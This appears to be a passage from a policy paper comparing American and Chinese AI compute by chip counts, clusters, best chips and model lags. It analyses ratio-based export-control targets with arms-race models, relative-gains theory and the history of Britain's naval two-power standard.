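
In newer figures, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, about four times as many. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, about 26 times as much. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. With only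 Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

A 26-to-one ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's production is compatible with a seven-to-one ratio between the American and Chinese stocks of chips. China's stock includes imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, as well as chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others, none of which count towards Huawei's production. The production ratio also leaves out Google and AMD on the American side, and includes Nvidia chips that go to Europe or the Gulf. But production does indicate where the stocks are heading. If China could get no more foreign chips, the ratio of the two countries' stocks would gradually move towards the ratio of their companies' output.

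### Large clusters

CSIS argues that national compute totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough compute in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American models.

Data on large clusters suggest a smaller American lead than most weighted totals do. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites an Epoch survey of AI supercomputers, in which the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's compute in early 2025 and countries other than China had 11.5 percent. That leaves about 14 percent for China, a ratio of roughly five to one. Even this may overstate the lead. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that readers should treat the Chinese figure as a minimum, because such data include only verified Chinese systems. CSIS expects China to hide some clusters, for instance at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would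 not stand out, and thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years later.

The gap between the largest individual sites is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore hold more than 1.1 million. CSIS was referring to clusters of about 100,000 chips when it judged that China could match the largest American training runs. To match Colossus 2, China would have to put more than half of all the compute within its borders at one site.

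### The best chip

Officials can compare countries' best chips more easily than their total stocks of chips, because manufacturers publish specifications, but the size of the lead depends on which specification they choose. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, nearly seven times the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of the 950. If the Huawei chip costs about half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two chips provide equal bandwidth per dollar.

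The gap can also be measured in years. Epoch expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, which is a lag of four years. It expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. But it also expects the performance ratio to grow from about 7 to about 17.5 by next year, because Nvidia is improving its chips so quickly. A government with a ratio target would therefore conclude that its lead had more than doubled, even though it would see little change if its target were set in years.

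A country's best chip is also a poor guide to its total chip production. McGuire points out that Huawei's Ascend 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. By this measure China is going backwards in 2026, even though Epoch expects Huawei's production to nearly double that year.

### Months between models

Analysts can express the gap between American and Chinese AI models in months by giving both countries' models the same tests and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese score. The result is how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now. A lag target concerns how long Chinese models will need to catch up, which this method does not measure.

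Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more", with American models ahead on tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks. In November Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the gap as widening from a range of three to six months to nine months, as Washington and American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

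These estimates agree fairly well, but the differences between them are too small to establish a trend. A different choice of tests could easily change the result by three months, and outsiders can test only the models that companies make available. By Wang's estimate, a government that had promised an 18-month lead would have a lead of nine months at most.

Comparing models captures software efficiency, which chip counts miss. Chan describes how Chinese laboratories, short of chips, build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and store numbers in less precise formats. Such methods help explain how a country with perhaps a seventh of the compute can be months rather than years behind. Parrack still thinks the compute advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, because more chips can run more AI workers.

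| Yardstick | American lead | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3 to 1 | Performance, smuggled and rented chips |
| Weighted stock by location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7 to 1 | Chips rented abroad |
| Weighted stock by user (ChinaTalk, with 15 million for the United States) | 5 to 1 | Wear, memory speed |
| Large clusters, early 2025 (CNAS) | 5 to 1 | Unverified Chinese clusters |
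| Yearly output, Nvidia against Huawei, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 26 to 1 | Other makers, imports, existing stock |
| Best chip, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 to 1 in calculations, 2 to 1 in memory bandwidth | Quantity, software |
| Best models, November 2026 (Freedom Frequency) | 6 to 9 months | Unreleased models, number of users served |

Two-to-one and twenty-to-one targets are still easy to judge, because every estimate of the two countries' stocks puts the United States' lead between those ratios. A ten-to-one target is much harder to judge, because it falls within AI Frontiers' range and is not far above Parrack's figure. Officials who say the country is meeting that target and opponents who say it isn't could both cite a respectable estimate.

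### The dispute over Huawei's output

The Commerce Department forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, while AI Frontiers reports an estimate of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to McGuire, the same firm estimated that Huawei had enough silicon for 1.5 million dies but only enough high-bandwidth memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Each 910C chip contains two dies (single pieces of silicon), so 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips. The two accounts of SemiAnalysis's estimate may therefore differ mainly over how much memory Huawei had. Epoch AI, looking back in 2026, also estimates 800,000 chips.

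Foreign parts help explain how Huawei could have made so many AI chips. According to RAND, it used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC, with the combined computing power of about a million H100s. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Counting only chips made entirely in China would give a much lower number than counting every chip Huawei finished.

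Under Moolenaar's 10 percent cap, the number of chips American companies could sell to China would depend on which estimate of Huawei's output was used. His letter used a figure of 14 million American chips, which gives a ceiling of 1.4 million for China. If China had no other chips, American companies could sell it 1.2 million if Huawei made 200,000, but only 600,000 if Huawei made 800,000.

China does have others. With 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States, the ceiling would be 1.5 million. The disputed 600,000 Huawei chips would be worth about 460,000 H100-equivalents if they were all 910Cs. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch, so its total fits the higher estimate. Subtracting 460,000 from that total gives one that fits the lower estimate.

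| What counts as China's compute | Sales allowed if Huawei made 200,000 | Sales allowed if Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 590,000 | 130,000 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 140,000 | None |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | None | None |

An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so BIS could approve more than half a million H200s or none, depending on how it settled two questions that experts disagree on.

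Moolenaar wanted the intelligence agencies to produce the estimate every year. AI Frontiers objects that they are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one mistake in a yearly estimate would lead BIS to wrongly approve or block a whole year's orders. The effects would outlast the correction, because chips work for several years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that China had imported before the 2023 controls.

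BIS's January 2026 rule limits China's purchases of each chip model to half of what American customers have bought. BIS has an easier task under this rule because it can ask Nvidia for sales records, whereas it cannot ask Huawei. Outside estimates of the limit still differ. CNAS calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that American customers had bought 85 percent of Nvidia's H200s, while AI Frontiers thought the rule might allow as many as 2 million.

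### How uncertainty tightens a target

A cautious government may decide that it must meet its target even if its rival has as much compute as the evidence allows. Suppose the target is ten to one, and the United States accepts ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with an upper limit of 4.8 million. It would need 28 million to have ten times the best estimate, but 48 million to have ten times the upper limit, which is about 17 times the best estimate. In general, the government's effective target ratio is its stated ratio multiplied by the upper limit and divided by the best estimate.

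A revised estimate can raise the computing power needed to meet a relative-lead target, even if neither country has installed a chip. ChinaTalk first estimated that smugglers brought 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. It raised the estimate to 312,000 after news broke that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If a government had relied on ChinaTalk's estimate, the revision would have added 720,000 H100-equivalents to what the United States needed for a ten-to-one lead. The actual balance of computing power had not changed, and Epoch AI thinks that breaking up such operations may reduce smuggling in future.

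If China hides its factories' output and its data centres, as CSIS expects, the upper estimate of how many chips it has will also rise. A government that plans for the worst will then tighten its export controls, and China would lose imports even if it does not have those chips.

According to AI Frontiers, the real difficulty is "choosing how to be wrong". It says officials who fear selling too much should assume that China has more compute than it seems to, and those who fear hurting American companies should assume it has less. White House officials, however, treated Huawei's strength as a reason to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, and that they had found a Huawei system of 384 chips to be as good as Nvidia's best system of 72. Moolenaar replied, in a letter from the House Select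 Committee on the CCP (2025), that the Huawei system needed more than five times as many chips and that total compute was what mattered. He argued that China was weak in order to stop the sales, but under the ceiling in his own SCALE Act, a forecast of a few million Huawei chips would have been a reason to refuse them.

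## Keeping a ratio: building more or holding the rival back

Under a ten-to-one target, the leader must add ten chips for every chip its rival gains, so refusing to sell the rival one chip can look more attractive than building ten more. How much the refusal helps depends on the form of the goal, as some simple algebra shows. The derivations below are original unless a source is cited.

### What one denied chip is worth

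A ratio target requires the leader's stock of compute to be at least *r* times the rival's. If the rival adds one unit, the leader has to add *r* units, so preventing that unit saves the leader from building *r* units. Preventing it saves only one unit if the leader wants to stay a fixed number of units ahead, and none if the leader has an absolute goal.

A government with a ten-to-one target would therefore gain by spending up to the cost of ten chips to stop its rival from getting one. Under the SCALE Act's twenty-to-one ceiling, the limit would be the cost of twenty. The expense might be lost export sales, compensation for an ally that gives up its own sales, more customs inspectors, or a cyberattack. Destroying a chip by sabotaging the rival's data centre improves the ratio as much as blocking its export, so a government that prefers refusing licences must have other reasons, such as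 law or fear of retaliation.

Selling a chip to China sets the United States back further when both countries draw on the same limited supply. If an American company sells China a chip that an American customer would otherwise have bought, *x* falls by one and *y* rises by one, which puts the United States 11 units further from a ten-to-one target. This partly justifies the January 2026 rule that exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

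| Goal | Own units saved by preventing one rival unit | Own units needed to make up for one diverted to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed difference | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio of 2 to 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio of 10 to 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Ratio of 20 to 1 | 20 | 21 |

A lag target for compute also implies a ratio. Josh You found that new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If the leader's stock grows at that pace, an 18-month lag is two doublings, or a ratio of about four to one.

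Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them, but these values rest on the assumption that the leader's extra chips have no use except to keep up the ratio. If ten more chips would pay for themselves, building them costs the country nothing on balance, so denying the rival one chip saves nothing. Denial becomes valuable when the leader has run out of profitable uses for chips, or when a shortage of memory, electricity or factory capacity makes further building expensive.

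Export earnings could also pay for building more than the rival. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that a state is better off trading, even if its partner might gain more, as long as it does not have to spend its whole gain on arms to protect itself. He was criticising the view that a state should refuse profitable trade because its partner might use a larger gain to dominate it.

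Morrow's test is very hard to pass under a high ratio. Suppose a chip sells for four times its production cost and the maker can produce as many as it likes. The profit on one exported chip then pays for three more at home. That is enough to meet a fixed-difference or two-to-one target, but a country with a ten-to-one target would need ten more, so the export price would have to be 11 times the production cost. An official with such a high target could therefore apply Morrow's reasoning correctly and still refuse nearly every sale.

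*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar ratio in its economic model of AI rivalry. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's. If the coefficient is ten, one unit of rival capability cancels ten of the country's own, the same rate of exchange as under a ten-to-one target. A government with that target can stop once its security by this measure reaches zero. In the model, however, each country wants as much security as it can get, so it always gains by adding capability or removing some of its rival's, no matter how large its lead.

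### When denial is the only means left

A leader may want to hold its rival back even when it doesn't need to. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, its rival has 10, and the target is a ratio of ten to one. If the rival adds 3 units, the leader must add 30 to stay on target. If it can do that, it doesn't need to stop the rival from building. But if it can add only 20, its total of 120 allows the rival only 12, so meeting the target requires preventing one of the rival's 3 new units.

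Both sides had to grow by 30 percent in this example. In general, a leader exactly at its target ratio can keep it by building more if it can at least match its rival's percentage growth. If it cannot, it must stop the rival from adding a number of units equal to the rival's stock multiplied by the difference between the two growth rates. If the rival has 10 units and would grow by 30 percent, but the leader can grow by only 20 percent, the leader must stop the rival from adding one unit.

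If the rival grows by 30 percent, the leader must also grow by 30 percent to keep its ratio, whether the target is two to one or twenty to one. A high ratio still makes the task harder, because the leader must add that 30 percent to a much larger base. A rival with 10 units can grow by 30 percent with one new data centre, while the leader may need ten, along with the power stations to run them and a large share of the world's advanced chip production.

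A country that starts above its target ratio can stay there for some time even if its rival's stock of compute grows faster. If it starts at 17 to one with a target of ten to one, and its stock grows by 80 percent a year while the rival's doubles, it will meet the target for about five years. A country that starts below its target can also reach it by building. Epoch AI puts the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at about seven to one. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year and China's doubled, the ratio would pass ten to one within two years without new restrictions on China. But the United States already restricts China's supply of chips, and China's stock would probably grow faster without those restrictions.

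Denial is the only means left when the leader's growth has a ceiling below the rival's, the leader has no margin above its target, and the terms of the comparison stay fixed. Governments can change those terms. In the example, the leader ends the year with 120 units against 13, or 9.2 to one, and has several ways to avoid denial:

- It can lower the target to nine to one.
- It can adopt a yardstick that favours its own chips, for instance by weighting them for performance.
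- It can count its allies. If they have 10 units, the total is 130 against 13 and the target is met.
- It can miss the target, as the United States missed its two-generation target in 2001, or persuade the rival to build less.

The limit on how fast a state can build is seldom purely physical. In *Arms Racing, Coercion and War*, Shortt (2009) assumes that a state can increase military production only at a rate proportional to its resources, but he notes that governments differ greatly in how much of those resources they can extract. In the Second World War, military spending ranged from 40 percent of national output in the United States to 55 percent in Britain. A government that says it can add only 20 units often means that it will not pay for 30. Holding the rival back is then the only means it is willing to use, a political choice that voters and allies can question.

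With a lag target, denial can become the only short-term remedy much sooner. Analysts measure the lead by counting back to the first American model that matched today's best Chinese one, and American laboratories cannot change that date. Suppose the measured lead is eight months and the target is 18. If an American company releases a far better model tomorrow, the measured lead will still be eight months. The new model will affect the figure only after Chinese models pass today's best American model. Until then, the lead can lengthen only if Chinese progress slows.

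A better American model would immediately lengthen the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level, but a government could only forecast that time. A lag measured in product generations also changes immediately with a new release.

### Caps that count home production

The 10 percent cap in Moolenaar's letter, which the Select Committee on the CCP published, counts the chips China makes as well as those it buys. The sales it permits therefore equal 10 percent of America's total, minus the chips China has already made or bought. America can sell one more chip for every ten it adds, but one fewer for each chip China makes.

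Suppose China's total is capped at 10 percent of the American total. If the United States has 1,000 units and China has 70, American companies may sell China 30 more. The next year the United States grows to 1,200 and Chinese factories add 40. The ceiling rises to 120, but China has 110 before any purchases, so permitted sales fall by two thirds, to 10, even though the American total grew by 20 percent.

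Once the United States permits no sales to China, it can maintain its ratio only by building more itself or limiting what Chinese factories produce. Suppose China has 100 units to America's 1,000, and Chinese factories then add 20. The United States must add 200 to stay at ten to one. If it can add only 150, China's ceiling is 115, and China exceeds it by 5. To prevent that excess, Washington would have to limit Chinese production by withholding lithography machines, spare parts, design software or high-bandwidth memory.

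A cap of this kind therefore tends to push controls further back in the supply chain. Officials first block exports of chips, then of the machines that make chips, and then perhaps of those machines' components. Each step affects more of the rival's industry, because a lithography machine can make chips for cars and telephones as well as for AI. The policy moves from denial towards containment even if nobody in government intended this. If the rival learns to make the machines too, the leader has no exports left to restrict and must build more, give up the target, reach an agreement, or use sabotage or force.

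If Moolenaar's "ever-widening gap" refers to the ratio, America's compute must grow faster than China's every year, even after the ratio reaches ten to one. To double the ratio in five years, America's compute must grow each year by a factor about 15 percent larger than China's. If China's compute doubled annually, America's would have to grow 2.3-fold each year.

### When both sides have a target

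The rival may also be aiming for a ratio in its own favour, rather than building at a given rate as assumed so far. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of Anglo-French naval rivalry with the Soviet-American nuclear competition, describes arms rivals as seeking a "desired force ratio". The state that starts the competition must respond to whatever the other deploys.

Suppose the leader wants *x* to be at least *r* times *y*, and the rival wants *y* to be at least *s* times *x*. Meeting both targets requires *x* to be at least *r* times *s* times *x*, which is possible only if *r* times *s* is at most 1. A leader that wants ten times its rival's compute and a rival that wants a tenth of the leader's can both meet their targets. If the rival wants a fifth, the product is 2, and at least one government misses its target whatever the two stocks are. Two states that both want parity can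 both succeed only if their stocks are exactly equal.

Goals based on defence are easier to reconcile. In Shortt's model, an attacker wins only if its forces exceed the defender's by more than a certain factor, which many military writers put at three. Each side can then feel safe with a third of the other's forces, and the product of the two goals is one ninth. Shortt draws the balances between one to three and three to one as a cone on a graph of the two sides' forces, within which neither side can attack successfully. A ratio of ten to one is far outside the cone, so a leader that reaches it leaves its rival open to attack, at least in military terms.

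Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, made a similar point about how one state's security measures tend to make others less secure. He argued that the problem eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive compute are hard to tell apart, since the same chips can run a hospital's software, find weaknesses in a rival's networks or repair a state's own. Compute also has no accepted equivalent of the three-to-one rule for judging the defender's advantage, so neither government can say what share of the other's stock would keep it safe.

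According to *To Arms Control or Not*, rivals with incompatible goals may still accept limits when neither believes it can force its preferred standard on the other. They may also use agreements to improve their position. In the 1950s and 1960s, American officials proposed that both superpowers scrap obsolescent bombers, which would have left the United States further ahead even though it would have destroyed more aircraft than the Soviet Union. Similarly, a leader with 100 units of chips to its rival's 10 could give up eight in exchange for one and raise its ratio from 10:1 to about 10.2:1, though it is unclear why the rival would agree.

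### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it in this form:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. Each country builds faster the more arms the other has (*k* and *l*) and slower the more it has itself (*a* and *b*), which Richardson attributed to fatigue from the cost. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that do not depend on the other side's arms. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

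Smith notes that one can also read *a* and *b* as the speed at which each country moves towards the level of arms it wants. This reading makes it easy to adapt the model to ratio targets. The leader wants *ry* and the rival wants *sx*, and each closes part of its shortfall in every period:

d*x*/d*t* = *a*(*ry* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *b*(*sx* − *y*)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, the leader wants twice the rival's stock, and the rival wants parity. At 20 units against 10, the leader has the ratio it wants, but the rival wants 20 units and starts building. The leader's ratio falls, so it builds too. Eventually the ratio settles at about 1.41 while both stocks keep growing. When the leader has 14.1 units and the rival has 10, the leader wants 20 and adds units at a rate of 5.9 per period, while the rival wants 14.1 and adds 4.1. Both stocks are then growing at a proportional rate of about 0.41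 per period, and this can continue indefinitely without either side reaching its target.

When both speeds equal 1, the ratio settles at √(*r*/*s*) and the growth rate is √(*rs*) − 1.

| Leader's target | Share the rival wants | Growth rate per period | Ratio the leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | All (parity) | 0.41 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | All (parity) | 2.16 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | A fifth | 0.41 | 7.1 to 1 |
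| 10 to 1 | A tenth | 0 | 10 to 1 |

The race stops only in the last row, where *r* times *s* is 1. The corresponding boundary in Richardson's original equations is where *ab* equals *kl*. Smith explains that the lines showing where each country would stop building are then parallel. Above that boundary, both stocks grow without limit. Below it, in the adapted version, they shrink towards zero, because each country's only reason to own compute is the other's stock. If both countries also have needs of their own, the stocks stop shrinking before they reach zero. With a two-to-one target, a rival that wants 40 percent of the first country's stock, and a need for at least 10 units each, the stocks settle at 20 and 10.

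A leader that closes its shortfall faster gets a higher ratio, but both stocks also grow faster. In the two-to-one example, a leader that closes its shortfall four times as fast as its rival gets a ratio of 1.7 instead of 1.4, and both stocks grow at a rate of 0.70 instead of 0.41.

Holding the rival back would stop this building race but replace it with a contest of restrictions and countermeasures. If export controls held the rival at 10 units, the leader would settle at 20, meet its target and stop building. The rival would still want 20 units but have only 10, so it would have a lasting reason to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or build factories to make them.

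It is doubtful how far real governments behave like this. Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support for them. Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as the influence of arms manufacturers, or because both countries are responding to a third. He cites surveys that found limited evidence of stable relationships of the kind Richardson proposed. India and Pakistan seemed to have such a relationship from 1962 to 1997, but it appears to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

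Britain's two-power standard, which Smith mentions as a historical example of such a reaction, was a rule tying the country's stock of arms to its rivals'. If two governments follow incompatible rules of this kind, the adapted equations predict a race, but they cannot predict whether the governments will follow the rules.

### Why relative position matters to states

The algebra assumes that a state has a relative-lead target, but political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether states care about their relative position. Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states mostly want to do well for themselves, so they can often cooperate. Structural realists hold that states also care about who gains more, and may refuse a deal that benefits both sides.

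Joseph Grieco, a realist, expressed the concern in a formula. A state's satisfaction with a deal equals its own gain minus *k* times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where *k* is the state's sensitivity to that gap. Suppose a chip sale is worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China. If *k* is 1, the United States' satisfaction is 10 minus 4, or 6, and it accepts the sale, but if *k* is 3, its satisfaction is 10 minus 12, or −2, and it refuses. Grieco expected states to have a higher *k* when dealing with adversaries than with allies.

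A ten-to-one target goes well beyond the concern for relative gains in Grieco's formula. In the formula, a state can offset each extra unit its partner gains by gaining less than one unit itself, however large *k* is, whereas under the target it needs ten. The comparison is loose, since Grieco was measuring benefits from agreements and the target measures stocks of chips. Still, a government could be as worried about relative gains as his formula allows and be satisfied with a fixed difference rather than a ratio.

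Duncan Snidal replied that the concern is strongest when there are only two states and weakens as their number grows, because a state that refuses a deal falls behind every state that accepts one. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, agreed that gaps in economic gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers. He added that a state is unlikely to become safer by reducing economic cooperation, because alliances can shift. Economic conflict, he argued, can also make a threat worse.

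The market for AI chips only partly fits Snidal's argument. When the United States refused to sell a machine to a Chinese institute in 1998, a German company supplied an equivalent, as he would expect. But the United States and China now hold more than four fifths of the compute that Epoch AI counts, and few companies outside the United States can supply a substitute for an Nvidia chip. That is close to the two-state case, in which Snidal also thought relative gains mattered most. Liberman's warning about economic conflict applies directly to chip controls, regardless of the number of great powers.

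Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained the concern differently. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves, but they care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, above all whether one of them could benefit from using force. If an attacker's losses from fighting would be small enough, a state that gains more from trade today may use the advantage to attack tomorrow. Its partner's smaller gain could then turn into a large loss, so cooperation breaks down. If the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits, the same unequal deal is safe, and both states accept it.

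Economists similarly assume that a monopolist and a small competitor both want profit and behave differently because their markets differ. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws this comparison in praising Powell, and argues that the usual labels obscure more than they reveal. Its example is a dispute between India and China in which China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants. When two states divide something fixed, one side's gain is always the other's loss, whatever either cares about. Two rivals can both have more compute, but under a ratio target they are in effect dividing something fixed, because their shares must always add up to 100 percent.

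If Powell is right, a government that wants ten times its rival's compute should be able to say what the rival could do with a fifth of the government's compute but not with a tenth. This might include cyberattacks, weapons design or using AI to build better AI. The answer would change with the technology and each side's defences, so the target should change too. If the ratio is written into statute, the law will still require the government to act on the same concern for relative gains after the danger that justified it has passed.

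The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), where Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realists' arguments. He thought Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Powell and Snidal both defended their work. Grieco's objection to Powell has some merit for AI, where officials also fear losing markets, prestige and influence over technical standards. But those losses would hardly justify treating one fewer chip for the rival as worth ten more of one's own. The justification would have to rest mainly on the threat of force, or of something equally serious.

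Later models have kept Powell's link between trade and future conflict. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) model two countries that divide their resources between consumption, productive capacity and arms while preparing for a possible conflict, and ask when trade would shift the future balance of power enough for one country to refuse it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) points out that a state that spends more on deterrence gets less out of living in peace, which gives its rival a reason to arm more as well. Outbuilding a rival is therefore not always a harmless alternative to denial, though the problem is smaller for chips that pay for themselves in civilian use.

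### What the arithmetic omits

The algebra treats all units of compute as equal and leaves out software, although a laboratory that halves the compute its model needs has in effect doubled its stock for that model. It also assumes that each government knows the other's stock.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair is stable on its own. He also discusses an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that some new military technologies bring increasing returns, meaning that a state gains more from each addition the more it already has. The leader's dominance then tends to grow, which gives weaker opponents reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorist attacks. If AI does speed up its own development, ratios between stocks may be of little use for predicting where the race is going or how the loser will respond.

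The equations don't include a decision to use force either. Richardson thought runaway growth in arms stocks could lead to war, but in the equations the stocks just keep growing, and Smith observes that this growth could as easily end in bankruptcy.

For denial, the most important omission is the rival's response. Suppose that for every ten chips the leader withholds, the rival eventually makes four that it would not have made otherwise. Each chip withheld then reduces the rival's total by only 0.6, so under a ten-to-one target the leader needs six fewer chips instead of ten fewer. If the rival makes 12 extra chips for every ten withheld, each chip withheld adds 0.2 to the rival's total and the leader needs two more, because a high ratio multiplies the losses from denial as much as the gains.

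## British naval standards and the ratios of 1922

For 25 years before the First World War, British governments set the size of their navy by comparing it with other countries' navies. They had no peaceful way to stop a large rival from building warships, so they relied mainly on building more than their rivals did. They also changed the target several times and settled their disputes with some rivals.

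### The two-power standard

In 1889 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, asked the House of Lords to approve £21.5 million for 70 warships, to be finished within four and a half years. According to Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 80)*, he cited a "general rule or maxim" that Britain's fleet should equal those of any two great powers that might combine against it. This two-power standard is usually dated from the resulting Naval Defence Act.

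Echevarria's *Strategy and Arms Races* (2015) lists 10 battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 smaller vessels in the programme. The record of Salisbury's speech gives 18 battleships and 10 smaller vessels, so Salisbury or the reporter probably swapped the two numbers.

Salisbury forecast that in 1894 Britain would have 77 armoured battleships, France 48, Germany 40, Russia 27 and Italy 19. The two largest foreign fleets, those of France and Germany, would total 88, 11 more than Britain's. Salisbury thought those two unlikely to combine, and added that many of their ships were small coastal-defence vessels. France and Russia together would have 75, so Britain would meet the standard against them. Whether Britain met the standard therefore depended, from the beginning, on a political judgement about which countries might fight on the same side.

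Critics doubted that Britain needed the ships. According to Hansard, one opponent reminded the Commons that Lord George Hamilton, the minister responsible for the navy, had told his constituents a year earlier that Britain's relative superiority was greater than it had been for years. Echevarria agrees that the Royal Navy already matched the French and Russian navies combined. He describes the act as an attempt to deter rivals by setting a standard so high that nobody would try to reach it. But France and Russia responded by raising their naval spending. Britain then added three battleships to the original ten and planned 12 more, along with 20 cruisers.

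Salisbury had expected to be accused of provoking other countries, and he compared the charge to the fable in which a wolf upstream blames a lamb for muddying its water. He said Britain had waited until the last hour while every other power armed. He may have been right about who started the buildup, but the French and Russian response still led to another round of British shipbuilding.

### Which navies to count

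The standard was easiest to apply while the next two largest naval powers, France and Russia, were also Britain's most likely enemies. By 1908 the next two were Germany and the United States, and few people in Britain expected to fight the Americans.

On 12 November 1908 the Liberal prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted a strict definition put to him by Arthur Lee, a Conservative MP, under which Britain was to have 10 percent more capital ships (the largest warships) than the next two powers combined (Hansard, 1908). Eleven days later Lee asked whether this meant the next two powers "whatever they may be, and wherever they may be situated". Asquith replied that he thought it did, under all foreseeable circumstances (Hansard, 1908).

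The following spring Winston Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, wrote to his constituents that building ships against the United States would be absurd. The Conservatives forced a debate in May 1909, reported in Hansard's *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard*. Asquith said that he had withdrawn nothing, but that a fleet based thousands of miles away could not count the same as one a few hundred miles away. If China built eight dreadnoughts, he argued, no sensible minister would treat them like eight German ones. He called the standard a rule of thumb and said such rules "ought to be servants and not masters".

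Lee replied that Britain had to consider what other powers were capable of, because their intentions could change. By his count, Britain had 46 modern battleships in service, while Germany and the United States had 41 between them. A 10 percent margin required just over 45, so Britain met the standard. But when Lee included ships under construction, Britain had 52 and the other two had 60, which left Britain 14 short of the 66 it needed.

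Asquith could therefore meet the standard without building any ships, by leaving out the United States. Lee was right that a government could abuse such discretion. But his own rule would have made Britain build more ships whenever the United States, a friendly country, expanded its fleet, even though that expansion had nothing to do with Britain's safety. The government kept to Asquith's version. In March 1911 Reginald McKenna, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), said that it stood by the definition of 1909 and not the answer of 1908 (Hansard, 1911).

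### The scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had turbine engines and main guns of a single large size. It outclassed every earlier battleship, and other navies copied it. Politicians and newspapers soon began to measure naval strength in dreadnoughts alone.

In March 1909 McKenna warned the Commons that Germany had sped up its warship building. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) reports that McKenna feared Britain's lead in modern battleships would shrink to 16 to 13 by 1911, and that Germany would probably have 21 big ships by the spring of 1912. A letter to The Spectator (1909) cited lower figures from his speech, giving Germany 13 dreadnoughts in April 1912 under the published programme and 17 if the acceleration was real.

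Germany actually had nine dreadnoughts in commission that April. A government that wanted 60 percent more than Germany, as Britain soon did, would have needed 15 based on the real number, 21 or 28 based on the figures in the letter, and 34 based on McKenna's highest figure. The Admiralty had asked for six new dreadnoughts in 1909, and some ministers wanted only four. After a public campaign, the government ordered eight. Uncertainty about a rival's stock of chips can similarly raise the number a government thinks it needs to meet its target.

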